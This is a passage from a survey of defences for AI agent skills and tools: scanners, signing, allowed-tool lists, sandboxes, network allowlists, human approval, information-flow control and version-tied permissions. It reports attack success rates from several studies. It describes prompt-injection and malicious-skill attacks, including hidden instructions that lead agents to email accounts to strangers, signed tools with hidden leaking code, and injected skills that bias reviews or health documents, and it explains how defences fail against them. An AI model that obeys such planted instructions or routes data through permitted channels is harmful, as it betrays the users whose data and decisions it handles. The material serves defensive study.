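A small test of NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, suggests how much review its findings need in ordinary use. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran it on 107 skills, plugins and configurations, without its optional language model stage, and read all 276 findings rated high or critical. Seven accurately described a risk, though not a malicious one, and the other 269 were false alarms. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that they had written as a test, but ten is too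 few for a reliable rate, and they knew what they had planted. The false alarms are consistent with the earlier company test, in which the scanner advised against official plugins.

Review can miss harmful content. Cisco warns users of its scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk" (quoted by Bhardwaj). A skill signed after review will also still verify later, even if a better scanner would then reject it. An organisation that has kept the fingerprints of its approved skills can at least find every installed copy and scan it again.

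### The case for signing anyway

Defenders of signing can accept all of this and still argue that it helps. A signature identifies a publisher who is responsible for the skill, limits who can release a version in that publisher's name, and gives users' software something to revoke. NVIDIA, which calls its skill signing an experiment, emphasizes the first benefit. Its signature lets developers confirm that a download is authentic, which they can't do from a familiar company name beside the skill.

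The name is useful only if someone has checked it. Li and colleagues report that no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so an attacker can publish under any name. If marketplaces accepted signatures from unverified publishers, the signatures would show that two skills came from the same publisher, but not who that publisher was. NVIDIA avoids this problem for its own skills by supplying its certificate separately. That works for a large company that users already know, but an unknown developer has no comparable way to become known.

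The argument that signatures limit the attack is stronger. Without them, a hostile version of a skill can come from anyone who controls the repository, the marketplace account, the download or the folder where the user keeps the skill. If the user's software checks signatures against the expected publisher, the attacker also needs the publisher's key. This check would have stopped the skill replacement in Copilot Cowork, where the intruder had access to the victim's files but would not have had a publisher's key. The July 2026 attacker, who copied Paperclip's skills under a similar name, could not have signed them as Paperclip. Signing would not have stopped AIR's test or a hostile email, because neither requires a change to the signed files.

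Revocation could help most against attackers who publish in bulk. One account in the ClawHavoc campaign published 677 malicious skills. If that account had signed them all with one key, and users' software had checked for revoked keys, revoking that key would have blocked every unaltered copy at once, including those already installed. But an attacker who expected this would use a different key for each skill. ClawHub required only an account more than a week old to publish, and if a new key were as easy to get, revoking one would barely hinder the attacker.

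## How much do tool restrictions limit a misled agent?

An integrity check can't stop a legitimate calendar skill from reading an email that contains malicious instructions, and few models resist such instructions every time. Designers of tool restrictions assume that someone will eventually mislead the agent, so they limit which tools, files and network addresses it can use. A program outside the model enforces these limits, so they still apply when the model is completely deceived.

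### Declared and available actions

Li and colleagues write A for all the actions open to an agent, such as reading files, contacting other computers and starting programs. D is the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and optional header fields. A user approves a skill on the basis of D, but the skill's instructions can direct the agent to do anything in A. The risk lies in the actions that are in A but not in D:

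`A \ D`

The skill format doesn't require authors to declare everything, and it doesn't require the agent program to hold a skill to what it declares.

Suppose an agent can read files and send email, and a skill for summarising reports declares only that it reads files. Then A is {read files, send email}, D is {read files}, and `A \ D` is {send email}. One report contains a hidden instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger. If the agent has the email tool, the accounts are sent if the model obeys. If the program removes that tool for this task, no email is sent even if the model is fooled and writes out the call, because the program has no email tool to run.

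The agent can still do harm without email. The hidden instruction could be to leave a large loss out of the summary, which requires only the actions in D. If the agent can also open web pages, it could leak parts of the accounts by putting them in the address it requests. To keep data in, a restriction therefore has to cover every tool that can send data out, including tools meant for reading.

D can also be too wide. If the skill declares email because some users want their summaries sent, `A \ D` is empty, but an attacker can still use the email tool when the user only wants to read a summary. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter rule that an action must be both within the scope of the user's current task and necessary for it. Agents don't seem ready to set such limits themselves. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark on which coding agents often left out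 permissions a task needed and included others it didn't.

### Lists of allowed tools

The skill format has an optional header field, allowed-tools, that seems suited to enforcing D, but Li and colleagues point out that the specification sets no rule for what an agent program must do with the list. The specification calls the listed tools "pre-approved", marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary between agents. Claude Code uses the field when it decides whether to permit a call, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it.

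Even in Claude Code the field doesn't restrict anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent may use the listed tools without asking the user until the user's next message, and every other tool remains available under the normal permission settings. If the summarising skill lists only the file-reading tool, the agent can still send email. A malicious author can remove approval prompts by listing many tools. The documentation warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way, and that Claude Code applies the field in non-interactive runs even in a folder the user has never trusted.

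The disallowed-tools field does remove tools while a skill is active, but the skill's author decides whether to include it. Users can also deny a tool to every skill through their own rules. Since version 2.1.282, an organisation can make Claude Code ignore allowed-tools in project and personal skills. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes that each skill come with a fuller list of actions to allow, deny or refer to the user, with limits such as restricting an action to a particular folder. The agent program would enforce the list while the skill runs.

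How much an enforced list of permitted tool calls helps depends on the kind of attack. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which turns a policy into such a list, on recorded agent runs. The main set had 72 runs that broke a skill's rules and 80 harmless ones. Progent caught 40 of the 72 but flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs, because the policies rarely listed every safe command. AgentSpec, which applies rules to one proposed action at a time, caught 34 of the rule-breaking runs and flagged 12 of the harmless ones.

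Progent did much better on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that use tools, where it caught 95.0% of the violations and flagged about 15% of the harmless runs. Most AgentDojo violations are visible in a single call, such as a command that the policy forbids, whereas in the main set the same command could be proper or improper depending on earlier steps. This explanation is plausible, though an independent test of Progent would be useful because Li, Chen and colleagues built a competing system. A list can remove the email tool from a summarising agent, but it can't easily distinguish between two emails that differ only in what the agent did beforehand.

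### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox can restrict both what a skill's scripts do and which tools the model calls, but how strongly depends on the product. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but with the user's full access in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation. Li and colleagues add that a skill doesn't have to state what it needs, so neither the user nor an auditing program can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough.

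Network limits are usually lists of permitted destinations. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, November 2026) tested such limits on tools that had a valid signature and did their advertised job, but also contained hidden code for leaking documents. Each protected document had a label that determined who could receive it and a random marker that would identify it if it leaked.

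One of these tools read scanned documents and sent invoices to an outside service cleared for financial data. Its hidden code also took personnel and board documents from earlier calls and sent them to the same service. With signature checking and pinning alone, the tool leaked data in all three trials. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files a tool can access and where it can send data, didn't stop the leak in any trial, because the data went to a permitted service. MCPGuard-Dynamic did block another tool's direct transfer to an unlisted computer every time.

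The researchers then had a language model write 91 further variants. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's computer and none of the 20 that used a permitted destination. The combined rate of 78% depends on this mix, so it is a poor estimate of how well such lists would work against real attackers, who would prefer a permitted destination if they knew of one.

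Aun and colleagues propose running each tool call in isolated copies of the tool. The copies start from a clean process that has never held user data, so nothing carries over from earlier calls. If a call involves several destinations with different clearances, each copy gets only the documents its destination is allowed to receive. The hidden code still runs, but it has no forbidden document to send. The table shows how often each protection allowed a leak in 153 attack runs (51 cases, each run three times).

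| Protection | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinning | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| Labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Isolated copies that receive all the call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Isolated copies that receive only permitted data | 0 |

Limits on files and destinations more than halved the leaks, so they are worth having even though they don't stop leaks to permitted destinations. The result of zero leaks for isolated copies is more convincing because Aun and colleagues also prove that, under stated assumptions, a copy can't pass on data it never received. But they wrote all the attacks themselves, and the results don't show how common such tools are.

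The isolation added little overhead in these tests. An agent completed all seven of its tasks, and a call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. But a tool that keeps information between calls has to store it through a controlled channel. The method also can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's server, so it treats that tool's replies as if they contained the most sensitive data the tool could have received. In one test, this blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

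The study covers only the disclosure of secret data by hidden code. A harmful command that carries no secret data, such as a request to delete a file, would not be blocked. If a hostile email leads an agent to misuse a legitimate tool, isolating the tool won't stop a harmful call that the policy permits.

### Human approval of irreversible actions

An agent program can keep a risky tool available but ask a person before each use. Asking about every action would produce far too many approval requests, so Metere proposes asking only about irreversible actions, which the program can't undo by itself, such as sending an email or making a payment. An edit to a local file is reversible if the program holds it in a buffer and can restore the old version. In the example, the agent could read and summarise freely but would need permission to send the accounts.

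User approvals can reduce how much tool restrictions interfere with ordinary work. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks every tool call against rules for the current task and asks the user when the rules don't settle whether to allow it. When all such requests were refused, agents retained 87.4% of their original task completion on average. With up to three approvals per task, they retained 95.1%. Web tasks depended on approval most because they involve more contact with outside sites. On these tasks, agents retained 78.5% without approval and 91.7% with it.

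None of this measures how well people recognise an attack. The attack tests for ClawGuard automatically refused every approval request, which a real user would not do. Metere argues that asking people less often would keep them from approving requests by habit, but offers no measurements.

The action that runs may also differ from the one the person approved. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a taxonomy of six ways this can happen, which was tested on one of Claude Code's approval hooks. Some products let developers turn most approvals off. According to Anthropic, the Agent SDK's bypassPermissions mode approves nearly every call that reaches the permission-mode stage of the SDK's checks.

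### Tracking where data may flow

An agent needs its email tool if the user wants a summary emailed. Information-flow control keeps the tool but restricts which data may reach it and which data may influence its use. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, are the best-known versions for agents. They build on a design in which one model plans the work without reading untrusted text, and another reads that text but can't call tools.

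Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, sent to a colleague named Ann. In CaMeL's version:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the report, obtains a summary and emails it to Ann.
2. The second model reads the report and returns a summary.
3. The software labels the summary to record that it came from the report.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks whether data with that label may go to Ann.

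A hidden instruction in the report can't add a second recipient, because the planning model never reads it. It can still distort the summary.

FIDES also labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes its policy as barring the agent from taking a consequential action from a context that contains untrusted text, and from disclosing confidential data to an unauthorised destination. FIDES can keep untrusted text out of the planner's context by storing it in variables that the planner can pass on without reading.

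These rules also block legitimate requests. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to the address printed in the report, a strict policy blocks the email because the recipient comes from untrusted text.

Estimates differ on how much these restrictions reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites AgentDojo results in which CaMeL was much more secure than simple tool filtering, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Their own system matched CaMeL's performance without those checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

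*SPA* (2026) tested an agent that fixed its plan before acting, both with and without flow checks. Without the checks, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody attacked it, and attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks, a drop of nearly half. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the fixed plan.

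AgentDojo may no longer be hard enough to show how much flow tracking improves security. In the ClawGuard tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any added defence, while attacks through skills and tool descriptions still succeeded against both. AgentDojo results are therefore much better evidence of flow tracking's drawbacks than of its benefits.

Human approval can recover some of the lost work. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the program asked a person about calls that failed the policy check, instead of refusing them. The paper's "approval load" measures how much human approval the whole set of tasks required. With OpenAI's o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks with a load of 36.8, while a successor, Prudentia, completed 73.2% with a load of 19.2. Prudentia shows the model the labels and policies so the model can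 plan to avoid calls that would need approval.

Flow tracking also takes time and tokens. *Flowsh* (2026) extends it to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. In the version designed for security, office-style tasks took 25% longer and used 55% more tokens, while command-line tasks took 34% longer and used 24% more.

The tracking can have gaps. An email sent only when an account balance exceeds some amount reveals something about the balance, even if the email doesn't mention the balance. CaMeL blocks the obvious form of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found an indirect form that it doesn't block. They also note that FIDES deliberately leaves some flows of this kind untracked. Aun and colleagues found that CaMeL also treated a tool's reply as public when the tool had kept private text from an earlier call, but only if someone had wrongly declared that the tool had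 no side effects.

As with other defences that fix the plan in advance, a hostile skill can still add steps because the planner has to read the skill. Something similar happens when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a case in which CaMeL kept injected text away from two agents' planners, but a third agent's planner read it directly and leaked private data.

### Permissions tied to a skill's version

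If a restriction is based on what a skill declares, someone has to check that the skill does only what it declares, and a later edit can invalidate that check. Metere's scheme ties permissions to the version that passed the check. Each skill has one of four trust levels, which determines when the program must get approval for an irreversible action.

| Level | Basis | When the program seeks approval |
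|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | For every irreversible action |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within D | For irreversible actions outside D |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a trial with agents that try to do damage | The same, with further checks on the log |
| Formal | A computer-checked proof shows that the skill stays within D | The same as for a tested skill |

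Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration for now. Under a stricter rule elsewhere in the paper, the program refuses undeclared actions outright.

Suppose a firm tests a calendar skill with hash 4f8b and lets it send invitations without asking. If the publisher signs a new version with hash c217, the old test result doesn't apply. The new version starts as unverified, and the agent must ask before sending each invitation until someone examines that version. Tying permissions to the hash is more useful than warning that the file has changed.

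Metere's largest experiment tested the audit log in 27,000 simulated runs. A fifth of the runs were normal, and in the rest the software inserted one of four faults, such as a change that bypassed the approval step or an approved action that affected the wrong file. Comparing the log with the files caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This shows that the comparison works, but none of the runs used a hostile skill to mislead an agent.

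In a second test, ten families of language models generated 9,724 messages, about half of them hostile. The open-source version of Metere's software stopped 76.3% of the hostile messages and none of the honest ones, while the full version stopped 80.2% of the hostile messages and 0.6% of the honest ones. According to Metere, the hostile messages that got through were ones the models had failed to make harmful. Metere's company makes the software, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests.

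The "tested" level is also weaker than its name suggests. To reach it, a skill must pass a trial in which the log matches what happened to the files. Metere acknowledges that a skill would still pass if it wrote harmful text to an approved file, or if the agent read data and secretly sent it elsewhere. The signer's examination therefore matters more than the trial.

ClawGuard inspects a skill before its first use and stores the verdict for that version, so an edited skill needs a new inspection. A language model makes the decision, and a mistaken approval lasts until the skill changes. As a second defence, ClawGuard sets rules for each task. Before the agent uses any outside tool, the model uses the user's request to list the sites, files and commands the task needs, and the user can correct the list. Fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored login keys, override the list.

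Zhao and colleagues tested five models on 84 cases from Skill-Inject and 438 from MCPTox. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Skill-Inject, undefended | With ClawGuard | MCPTox, undefended | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 13.1% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.3% | 10.7% | 39.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.5% | 11.9% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% | 6.0% | 35.6% | 12.8% |
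| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |

These large reductions come with the modest loss of completed tasks described above and about 5% more tokens. But a user who approved some of the doubtful calls could let more attacks through. The same model runs the agent, inspects the skill and writes the rules, so a weak model gets weaker protection. On suspicious skills from a public marketplace, ClawGuard raised the weakest model's rate of preventing data theft from 41% to only 67%.

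Most of the attacks that succeeded in Skill-Inject needed no forbidden action. One made the agent give certain websites a high review score without reviewing them. Another made it rewrite health documents to favour natural remedies over medicines. The agent used the right tools on the right files but produced a corrupted result. Zhao and colleagues list six such cases and write that they succeeded on every model, but their results show five succeeding on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

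VIGIL enforces a skill's written rules over a whole run, such as a rule that the agent must check an archive before deleting the original file. A language model translates the rules into a formal language. A program called a solver then checks whether the agent's next call would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. If it would, VIGIL blocks the call. On the 152 recorded runs used to test Progent, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations and flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs. A language model that read each whole run caught 48 violations and flagged 5 harmless runs.

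VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. Nearly all of that time went to the translation, which a company could do once per skill and reuse. The translation also caused some of the false alarms. For example, one skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out the word "bulk" and flagged the rescheduling of a single event.

VIGIL's rules aren't tied to a hash, unlike Metere's levels and ClawGuard's verdicts. If the rules came straight from the current skill file, a rug pull could rewrite them along with the instructions. A malicious author also has no reason to forbid the theft in the skill's rules, so the firm needs to add its own rules or keep an approved copy.

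Many of the violations VIGIL finds are mistakes rather than attacks. In 216 runs of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34. In one confirmed case, the agent ran Databricks commands without the version check that the skill required. The violations it missed involved actions it couldn't observe. For example, one script created an archive and deleted the original without the required check, but VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run the script.
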